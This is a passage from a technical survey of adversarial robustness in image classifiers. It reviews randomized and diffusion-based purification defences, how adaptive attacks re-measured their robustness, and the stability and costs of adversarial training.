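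They illustrate the argument with inputs that are single numbers. One class follows a normal distribution around −1 and the other around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The attacker may shift each input by ε towards the wrong side. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to cancel the average shift. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these results:

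| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The noise seems to help by the measure Gao and colleagues use, shown in the third column. But it causes so many errors of its own that fewer inputs overall survive the attack. Retraining and voting correct those errors but also restore the original vulnerability.

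Gao and colleagues found a similar result with real images when they applied up to six BaRT transformations to a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Further training on transformed images raised accuracy on unattacked images to more than 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Defences based on Gaussian noise also weakened, though less.

A 2020 comparison of perturbation defences seems to contradict this, because it found almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the model had seen the perturbations during training. Both findings can be true, because they may be based on different measures. In the example above, retraining lowers the third column but raises the fourth. The comparison also found that random changes worked no better than fixed ones, and that an attack made for one kind of defence usually worked on the others.

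Randomness does hinder an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can make only a few queries, as Gao and colleagues accept. Noise can also help prove a guarantee of robustness, but this is a separate use with its own evidence.

### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to predict the noise in a noisy picture. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues used one to clean images before classification. Their defence, DiffPure, has three stages:

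1. Add noise. DiffPure computes √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z, where z is random Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps grows. Generating a new image typically involves 1,000 steps, which leave almost pure noise. DiffPure stops after 100 on CIFAR-10, so the picture remains recognisable.
2. Denoise. The model estimates the noise in the picture and removes a little of it, then repeats this until it reaches a clean-looking image. The usual version also adds a little fresh noise along the way.
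3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, and the model, which has learned only from natural images, is meant to rebuild the picture without it. If ᾱ is 0.9 and colour values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

Li and colleagues found that adding noise in more steps steadily raised robustness and lowered accuracy on unaltered images. But according to *DiffAttack* (2023), which introduces an attack on such purifiers, a moderate amount of noise gives the most robustness, because too much damages the image so badly that the classifier fails even without an attack.

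### From 70.64% to 16.8%

DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The test used AutoAttack with an estimate of the gradient through the purifier. Computing the exact gradient normally takes a lot of memory, because software stores the calculations within every denoising step for the backward pass. A tester can use less memory by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing the rest when needed, which is slower but still exact.

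Li and colleagues ran a 200-step PGD attack on DiffPure, using exact gradients averaged over 20 random draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy on 512 images was 45.8%, and doubling the number of steps or draws made no real difference. Four earlier ways of testing the same defence had given higher accuracies. BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged, gave 81.4%, the designers' method gave 71.3%, and two later methods gave 53.5% and 51.1%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites a separate estimate of 46.84%, also based on exact gradients and averaging.

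Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, then gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. Their version of DiffPure, with a smaller diffusion network, kept 47.3% accuracy under PGD with averaging. This version lost most of its robustness when the attacker knew every random draw, and Liu and Wei report its accuracy as 16.8%.

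Liu and colleagues also tested the theory that the noise added at the start washes out the perturbation. If the theory were right, an attacker who knew only the exact noise added at the start should have weakened all versions of the defence by about the same amount. The usual version kept much of its robustness, because the attacker still did not know the noise added during denoising. A version that adds no noise during denoising lost almost all of its robustness. The protection seemed to come mainly from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise, regardless of the stage at which it was added.

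The fall from 71% to 46% corrects the original claim, because the attacker has the same knowledge and budget but searches better. The further fall to 16.8% reflects a different threat model, in which the attacker is told the random draws. Liu and colleagues say that this can be realistic if the attacker knows the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. A system that reuses a known seed would have this weakness. But a well-built system can draw fresh secret numbers for each image, and Carlini and colleagues list such numbers among the few things that designers may keep secret. The 16.8% figure therefore understates the defence's accuracy against an attacker who gets a single attempt. It is more useful as a measure of how much protection the purification itself provides.

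### What randomness hides and what purification removes

Liu and Wei turn this idea into an equation:

robust accuracy = accuracy when the attacker knows the draws + a remainder due to randomness.

In their own tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD without averaging and 59.3% with it, but 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same fixed draws. Fixing the draws therefore lowered accuracy by 48 points compared with plain PGD and 36 points compared with PGD with averaging, so the size of the drop depends on the attack as well as the defence. Li and colleagues' 45.8% came from a stronger attack, and if it applies to this version too, the drop is only about 22 points. On ImageNet, fixing the draws lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%, but both figures come from BPDA, a weak attack on diffusion purifiers, so the true figures are probably lower.

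Averaging does not remove the remainder, because EOT targets the purifier's average behaviour, while the image is purified with a single random draw. Liu and Wei compared the direction of each perturbation with that of the best perturbation they could find for the draw in use, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A perturbation made for a different draw scored 0.08 on average, and one made with EOT scored only 0.17.

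Liu and Wei go too far in calling the whole remainder gradient masking. Every draw may have a perturbation that defeats it, even though no single perturbation defeats most draws. An attacker who cannot know the draw then faces uncertainty that a better gradient would not remove. Nobody has established how much of the remainder comes from this uncertainty.

Liu and Wei's other main finding is that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean originals, although its designers described the purified images as matching the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. The largest change to any colour value grew from 0.031 to 0.316, about ten times the attacker's budget. A standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew when the starting images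 contained random noise instead of an adversarial perturbation.

The purifier nevertheless provides some real protection. When Liu and Wei fixed the random draws, the purifier moved all the images in a small neighbourhood to roughly the same new place and squeezed them together. The average radius of the group shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. They define the compression rate as

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

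where f here is the purifier and η is a small change to the image x. At a rate of 0.23, a change of length 1 reaches the classifier as a change of length 0.23, which is less likely to alter its answer.

This rate predicted robustness fairly well. Three versions of the purifier had average rates of 0.28, 0.23 and 0.20, and their accuracies with fixed draws were 10.9%, 23.7% and 34.9%. From the rates and the ordinary classifier's sensitivity, Liu and Wei predicted 10.6%, 26.0% and 40.9%. They propose "compression-based purification", a defence that would not depend on randomness. It would look for a purifier that squeezes neighbouring images together strongly while the classifier still labels the results correctly.

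They have not built one, and their compression measurements may not hold under attack, because they used random noise, whereas an attacker chooses the direction of the change. By their analysis, diffusion models mainly shrink changes that make an image look unnatural and largely preserve changes that turn one natural-looking image into another, so an attacker could look for changes that the purifier preserves. This might also explain why two of the three predictions were too high.

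### DiffBreak

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that even the later tests of diffusion purifiers overstated their robustness. They found mistakes in every earlier implementation of exact gradients they examined. In some, rounding could make the backward pass run the network at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others used too few random draws or left out part of the gradient.

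They also object to the usual test, which purifies the final attacked image once and checks the answer. An attacker whose spam or phishing image fails can often send it again and get a new random draw. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already made the same point about resubmission. An image that defeats 20% of random draws will defeat at least one of ten independent draws 89% of the time. If the defence instead purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, the attack will succeed less than 1% of the time.

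Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images with corrected gradients, AutoAttack and the usual budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 17.2% when the attacker needed only one of ten purifications to fail, and 39.5% under a majority vote. The first figure happens to be close to the 16.8% above, but here the attacker has many chances and does not know the random draws. It is again too pessimistic for a system that blocks users after one failure. The majority vote improves robustness for systems that allow repeated attempts, but it multiplies the computation needed for an already slow defence.

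*DiffBreak* also contains a theorem to explain the failures. A diffusion purifier is itself a neural network, so an attacker who follows the gradient through it can steer it towards producing images that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem undermines the argument that purified images must be natural and therefore safe. It does not determine how often such an attack will succeed within a given budget, which only experiments can show.

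Next, Kassis and colleagues changed the kind of perturbation. Ordinary attacks alter neighbouring pixels in different directions, and random noise easily masks these fine changes. Their low-frequency attack uses learned filters to spread smooth changes over groups of pixels. It is limited by a threshold on a measure of visual difference instead of an ℓ∞ budget. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. This attack goes outside the original budget, so its success is evidence that the defence is narrow. The evidence that DiffPure's measured protection is unstable comes from the corrected AutoAttack results.

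MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, shows how misleading a broken gradient can be. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, and its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not compute unless the user asks for it. When Kassis and colleagues included it in their attack, accuracy was 25.8% under a majority vote of 128 purifications. It was 2.7% when a single failure among the 128 counted as a successful attack, but much of the difference between these two figures comes from the stricter way of counting.

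### Attacks that carry over from one purifier to another

An attacker may not know which purifier a system uses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They optimised perturbations through a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested them without further adjustment on eight other purifiers: two blurring filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion methods. They limited the perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

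The attack succeeded on 63.6% of images against DiffPure, on 58.0% against the most resistant purifier and on more than 94% against the blurring filters. The reported average of 80.4% includes an undefended model, but the eight purifiers alone average 79.5%. Blurring alone made the classifier wrong on 11% to 13% of unaltered images, compared with less than 5% for DiffPure, so some of the failures were not due to the attack.

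By contrast, ordinary PGD aimed only at the classifier succeeded on just 6.0% of images against DiffPure, so purification does protect against attackers who ignore it. An attacker who accounts for some purifier can do much better, even without knowing which one the system uses, so switching between purifiers at random is unlikely to help much. The experiment did not test attackers who know nothing about the system, because every system used the same classifier and the attacker had full access to it.

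Wang and colleagues suggest that defences with the same aim remain sensitive in the same parts of an image. They found overlapping sensitive regions for every pair of purifiers, which supports but does not prove this explanation. Some attacks also transferred between adversarially trained classifiers, but at a much lower rate, with an average success rate of 5.8%.

### Attempts at repair

Li and colleagues' own defence, ADBM, trains the purifier on attacked images. The purifier is a diffusion model trained to turn a noisy attacked image back into the clean original. On CIFAR-10, ADBM was on average 4.4 percentage points more robust than DiffPure. The gain is modest, and purification loses some of its original appeal because the purifier is now trained on particular attacks.

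TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, makes a larger claim without such training. It adjusts the image repeatedly instead of passing it once through noising and denoising. In each round, the simplest version does the following:

1. It adds a lot of noise to the current image and denoises it, which gives a coarse version that keeps the overall structure but loses detail.
2. It adds a little noise and denoises it, which gives a fine version that keeps more detail but perhaps also more of the perturbation.
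3. It moves the image towards the target coarse + γ · (fine − coarse).

If a pixel is 100 in the coarse version and 110 in the fine one, γ = 1.5 gives a target of 115. The method deliberately exaggerates the detail that the coarse version lost. In the designers' tests, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks was highest at γ = 1.5 and fell at larger values.

Wesego and Rooshenas reported that TARO, their purification defence, reached up to 88.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under PGD with EOT. However, the attack took only 20 steps and used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. When they ran AutoAttack through the full purification process on 128 images, the accuracy of TARO's two-scale version fell from 88.3% to 71.1%. The DiffPure paper had also reported about 71% under AutoAttack, but better attacks later lowered that figure.

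A variant of TARO that includes a learned model of adversarial perturbations did better, with robust accuracy of 87.5% under the full AutoAttack and 90.1% under *DiffBreak*'s low-frequency attack, though the low-frequency test used only 64 images, repeated three times. Wesego and Rooshenas also removed a step that blocks part of the gradient inside TARO, and robust accuracy under PGD changed by less than two points. This is good evidence that the blocked gradient, one possible source of false robustness, does not explain TARO's results.

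The strongest test may still have been too weak. An earlier purifier, Score-Opt-O, scored 65.0% in the comparison under approximate PGD but 74.2% under the full AutoAttack, which should have been harder. Different settings or the small sample might explain this, but the full attack was not reliably the stronger one. The basic version of TARO also did much worse against ℓ2 changes, with about 69% accuracy. Adding a term to keep the coarse and fine versions consistent raised this to 89%, so the best settings depend on the kind of attack the designer expects.

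Other proposals would make the attacker's gradient less useful. Liu and colleagues suggest making gradients vary more between random draws, as well as improving purification. Kassis and colleagues suggest purifiers whose random behaviour is kept private, but warn designers to avoid gradient masking. Secret randomness can protect a system, but a test has to distinguish attacks that fail because the attacker doesn't know the random values from attacks that fail because they were poorly chosen.

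Many tests cannot do this because they still use BPDA, which computes gradients as if the defence did nothing to the image. This works reasonably well for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave an image almost unchanged, but it gives a poor gradient for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, BPDA with averaging succeeded on 15.8% of images against DiffPure, compared with 63.6% for the attack through a simplified diffusion purifier. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still uses BPDA with EOT for its adaptive test, because exact gradients through the purifier would take too much computing. Any robustness measured this way may shrink under a better gradient, as DiffPure's 81.4% did.

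## How steady is the protection a model gains from adversarial training?

Adversarial training changes the model rather than the input. Among defences without certificates, it has held up best under re-testing. But the training can fail in ways that the usual measurements don't detect, and its results depend on the data, the size of the network and several settings.

The goal set by Mądry and colleagues is to find the weights θ with the lowest average worst-case loss:

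min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here E stands for the average over the training data. In practice, training alternates between searching for the perturbation δ and adjusting the weights θ:

1. Take a batch of training images and hold the weights fixed.
2. Run PGD on each image from a random starting point, typically for seven to ten steps.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the correct labels.
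4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and a run often lasts 100 epochs or more.

The search in step 2 has to start over each time because perturbations that caused errors earlier may no longer do so. Running ten PGD steps per batch also makes training take roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

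### TRADES

In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, a widely used variant that separates accuracy from robustness:

min_θ E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{‖δ‖≤ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ].

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the model's output under attack, whether or not the original output was correct. The weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

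Suppose two networks each choose between two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 98% on an unaltered image and 85% under attack, and network B gives it 88% and 86%. The first term of the loss is 0.020 for A and 0.128 for B, and the divergence, which is multiplied by β, is 0.099 for A and 0.002 for B. With β = 1, the totals are 0.119 and 0.130, so training favours A. With β = 6, a common choice, they are 0.615 and 0.138, so training favours B, whose prediction is less accurate on the unaltered image but steadier under attack.

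The designers saw the same effect on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from about 89% to 85% but raised accuracy under PGD attack from about 49% to 57%. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the model trained with β = 6 at 53.1% under stronger attacks.

### Why it survives re-testing

An adversarially trained network is an ordinary classifier with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, so an attacker can run PGD on it directly. Croce and colleagues require these same three properties for the RobustBench leaderboard, because defences that break these rules often hinder the attack without making the model much more robust. The training attack also resembles the attacks that testers use later, so those tests are less likely to give surprising results.

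Better attacks still lower the measured accuracy, but only by a few points. For example, Rice, Wong and Kolter reported 58% accuracy under attack for a 2020 model that RobustBench lists at 53.4%. Results are also consistent across training runs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compares published results for networks trained several times with different random seeds. With standard PGD training on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 44.3% under AutoAttack and 44.5% under a second strong attack, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.1 points.

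### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with PGD takes a lot of computation, so researchers turned to one-step attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method. In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that this could work if each attack began from a random point. They also identified a failure known as catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to PGD but still resists the one-step attack.

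Pan reproduced the failure with plain one-step training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. Three runs with different seeds all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. To see the collapse in detail, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The model still resisted the one-step attack used in training, so the training loop showed no sign of the problem. Even three-step PGD was misleading, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86% as the real robustness disappeared.

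This is gradient masking that develops by accident during training. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace it to a lack of variety in the training attack. If every perturbation has the same size, the model can learn to answer correctly only at the points the attack reaches. When they tested a collapsed network with one-step attacks, its accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255, although a smaller change should be easier to resist. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, where a model learns a special response to one trigger pattern. The protection is therefore narrow as well as unstable, since the model resists little except the attack it trained on.

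Pan offers an explanation for why training does not correct the problem. One can keep a running average of the weights, w̄, by replacing it after each batch with

0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w,

where w is the current weights. This average changes slowly and stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The loss therefore gives training almost no reason to return.

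### Attempts to prevent the collapse

A random starting point helps but is not reliable. Later methods add more noise or, like GradAlign (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), penalise the model when its gradients point in different directions at nearby points. The table shows average accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255, for some of the methods in Pan's comparison, along with the standard deviation between runs. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

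| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
| One step from a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |
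| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 |

ELLE, which encourages the loss to behave linearly near each image, varied so much on CIFAR-10 that its average is a poor predictor of any one run. NuAT, which penalises certain patterns in how the outputs change under attack, was steady on CIFAR-10 but did badly on the two harder datasets, so testing on CIFAR-10 alone would not have revealed this weakness.

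Pan's own method uses a running average of the weights as a backup. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, it replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this rule, compared with none of four with it. Training with the rule took about half as long as PGD training.

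The evidence for the rule is weaker than it appears from the table. The rule acted in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on the other two datasets, where the gains came from the underlying training method. Pan calculates that four successes out of four are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while with a threshold of 10 the rule acted one epoch later and the final accuracy was 7.9%. In another case, a collapsed network kept a high PGD score on the held-out images, so the rule would not have detected the problem. The rule also cannot rescue plain one-step training, because the averaged weights eventually deteriorate there too.

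SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, instead varies the size of the attack's step. It compares the gradients before and after a step and computes a ratio r, which is 1 if the gradient has not changed. The largest step for the next batch is then

0.02 / (1 − r), up to a maximum of 16/255.

Each colour value gets a random step between zero and a limit that depends on r. If r is 0.5, the limit is 0.04, or about 10/255. If r falls to 0, which means the loss surface bends sharply, the limit is 0.02, or about 5/255. The method uses gradients that training already computes, so it adds almost no computation.

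The benefit was clearest on PathMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of tissue. SORA had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier methods that had done well on standard datasets had 1.9% each. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA had 18.6% and the other two had 15.5% and 17.2%.

Teymourian and colleagues attribute SORA's success partly to the variety of its perturbations, but their results only partly support this. On PathMNIST, removing the random choice of step sizes hardly changed accuracy under PGD (from 45.6% to 45.4%), while removing the rule that adapts the step to the loss surface cut accuracy to 17.2%. Adapting the step size seems to matter much more than drawing it at random.

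### Robust overfitting

Training with full PGD usually avoids this sudden collapse but has a slower problem. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter found that accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines, even as accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving. They called this robust overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 example, accuracy on attacked test images jumped to about 57% soon after they reduced the size of the weight updates at epoch 100, but fell to about 49% by the end of training. This affects comparisons between defences, because two designers can get results about 8 points apart from the same run if one reports the best weights and the other reports the final ones.

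The simplest remedy is to test the model on held-out images during training and keep the version that does best under attack (early stopping). Averaging the weights also helps. In Pan's comparison, which uses the best version from each method, averaging still coincided with a gain of about 6 points for PGD training on CIFAR-10. Reduced overfitting may not explain all of that gain, since averaging can also improve a model in other ways. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that early stopping and averaging only partially solve the problem.

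One explanation is that models memorise labels that give all the probability to one class, even for images that are hard to learn. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reviews evidence for this. One response is to replace these labels with a running average of the model's own predictions, which are less extreme. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) suggests another explanation, that the model first learns features shared by several classes and later forgets them in favour of features specific to one class. It reports the same forgetting, in a more extreme form, during catastrophic overfitting.

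A more ambitious proposal changes the attack used in training. PGD maximises the loss, but an image with a higher loss is not always closer to being misclassified. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that looks for the perturbation that most raises a wrong class's score relative to the correct one. The model then trains on that perturbation with the usual loss, so the attacker and the model no longer have exactly opposite goals. In the paper's experiments, robust overfitting disappeared. If this also holds for larger networks and other data, part of the problem lies in the standard objective and not just in training for too long.

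### Sensitivity to other settings

TRADES can also mask gradients. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, discusses a 2025 paper by Li and others (not the group that developed ADBM), who found that masking was more likely with small batches, low values of β and high learning rates, which make each update move the weights further. The affected models had high accuracy under PGD but much lower accuracy under AutoAttack, so a designer who chose the best model by its PGD score could pick one that was less robust than it appeared.

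Li and colleagues suggest monitoring how close the training attack comes to a local maximum of the loss and adding random noise to the training images if this measure suddenly worsens. Their result means that training a new model with TRADES is not enough to establish that it is robust, though it does not undermine TRADES models that have passed strong tests.

Robustness also depends on the activation function, which each unit in a neural network applies to its input. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply this function bends. With TRADES and two other training methods, robust accuracy was highest when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. For the common function x/(1 + e^(−αx)), the largest second derivative is α/2, so this range corresponds to α between 8 and 20, whereas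 the usual value is 1. Yu, Su and Zhu trained only one network for each setting, so the broad pattern is more convincing than the exact limits.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary models do. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On average, they were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and by 8.5 on ImageNet for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the average difference was 3.5 points.

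These averages include models from as early as 2018, and about half of the comparisons use a related design because no figure was available for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points. Some robust models were also trained on extra images that the ordinary networks did not use, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

Researchers disagree about whether some loss of ordinary accuracy is unavoidable. In 2019, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used an artificial problem to argue that it can be. Suppose one input matches the correct answer, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Another 10,000 inputs are very noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, but each leans towards the correct answer by 0.03 on average. Averaging these weak clues gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.06 makes them all lean the wrong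 way, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this example, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

The proof applies to data with this structure, and photographs may not have it. In 2020 Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distance between images of different classes in several collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest pairs were about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, while attacks are usually limited to changes of 0.031. A classifier could therefore label every image in the collection correctly and keep that label under any change within the limit. The images don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but a network may still be unable to learn such a classifier from a limited number of examples.

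Learning from limited data may be the main difficulty. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need significantly more labelled data than ordinary learning, even for simple artificial problems. For a given network and training set, there is a trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy, as the effect of β in TRADES shows. With more data, however, both can rise, so at least part of today's trade-off is avoidable.

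### What more data and larger networks have bought

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers have added unlabelled photographs and, more recently, images from diffusion models. RobustBench lists four models with the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, that show how much this has helped:

| Year and training data | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
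| 2020, CIFAR-10 only | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020, with extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021, with generated images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023, with images from a better generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The training methods also changed between 2020 and 2023, so the data may not explain the whole gain. But larger networks have brought smaller improvements. With the 2023 method, a much smaller network had 67.3% robust accuracy, 3.4 points less than the network in the table.

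In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues studied these effects by training networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of generated data. They then fitted formulas to predict robust accuracy from the computing used. The formulas helped them choose a more efficient combination of network size and data, which reached 73.7% robust accuracy. The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would rise more slowly with further scaling and level off near 90%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes part of this limit to the test itself, since some attacked images also fool people and arguably no longer deserve their original label. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' measurements, because an altered image can look like another class without being close to any real photograph of that class.

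Bartoldson and colleagues' network still led Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table in May 2026, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. An attacker can change a correct answer to a wrong one on about a fifth of the test images. The best ImageNet model, by Xu and colleagues, had 59.68% robust accuracy against attacks with a budget of only 4/255, and 78.62% accuracy on unaltered images. Its robust accuracy was just 0.12 points higher than that of a model from early 2023. The tables cover downloadable models and contain none from 2025 or 2026, so they may miss recent progress.

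Additions to these networks have been less dependable than the training itself. MeanSparse modifies a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. According to Bunzel, it raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack to 75.28%, which would be the highest score. RobustBench lists the modified network at 73.10%, below the original, presumably because a stronger attack lowered the figure. In all six cases where RobustBench lists a network with and without MeanSparse, the modified version is 0.3 to 2.1 points less robust.

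In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a different addition, which classifies images by their distance from typical examples of each class. Wang warns that this makes gradients unreliable and that an ordinary test would overstate the protection, so he or she tests it with perturbations made on several substitute models, including the original network without the addition.

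## Does protection against one kind of perturbation extend to others?

Each robust accuracy in the last section applies to one norm and one budget, but a real attacker can choose a different kind of change. A network that resists small ℓ∞ changes often has some protection against small changes in other norms, but it can have almost none against rotations, distortions or colour shifts.

### Why one norm covers so little

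Each norm allows changes that another forbids. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, so an ℓ1 budget lets an attacker alter a few values a lot. With a typical ℓ1 budget of 12 and colour values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn four black pixels white. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids this, because no value may change by more than 0.031. But it lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031, which gives an ℓ1 length of about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget.

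Many ordinary edits exceed both limits. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes the values along it by 1. Adding 0.1 to every red value makes the picture only slightly redder, but the change is three times the ℓ∞ budget and more than eight times the ℓ1 budget. A patch of 7 by 7 pixels covers less than 5% of the image but can completely change the pixels it covers. Standard adversarial training includes none of these changes, so it doesn't train the network to resist them. Durgule's experiment showed that protection may not even extend to a larger budget in the same norm.

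In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) measured how far protection against one kind of perturbation extends to another on CIFAR-10. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8, and tested each network on 1,000 images. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

| Perturbations in training | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Both |
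|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training on ℓ1 changes gave considerable protection against ℓ∞ changes, but training on ℓ∞ changes gave much less protection against ℓ1 changes. The network trained on ℓ∞ changes had only about 9% accuracy against an attacker that rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels, compared with 5.9% for the undefended network. A network trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack.

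### How robustness to different perturbations can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh argue that making a model more robust to one kind of perturbation can make it less robust to another, because a feature that is reliable under one attack may be easy to change under the other. They show this with Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem from the last section, which has one reliable input and 10,000 noisy ones that each lean slightly towards the correct answer, +1 or −1.

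An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift all the noisy inputs so that they tend to indicate the wrong class, but can hardly change the reliable input. A classifier that uses only the reliable input therefore withstands this attack, while one that adds up the noisy inputs fails. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the reliable input from +1 to −1, which lowers the first classifier's accuracy from 95% to 5%. The second classifier is still right about 99.9% of the time after the flip. Using the ℓ1 budget on the noisy inputs instead would move their sum by only 2, when it is typically about 300 away from zero.

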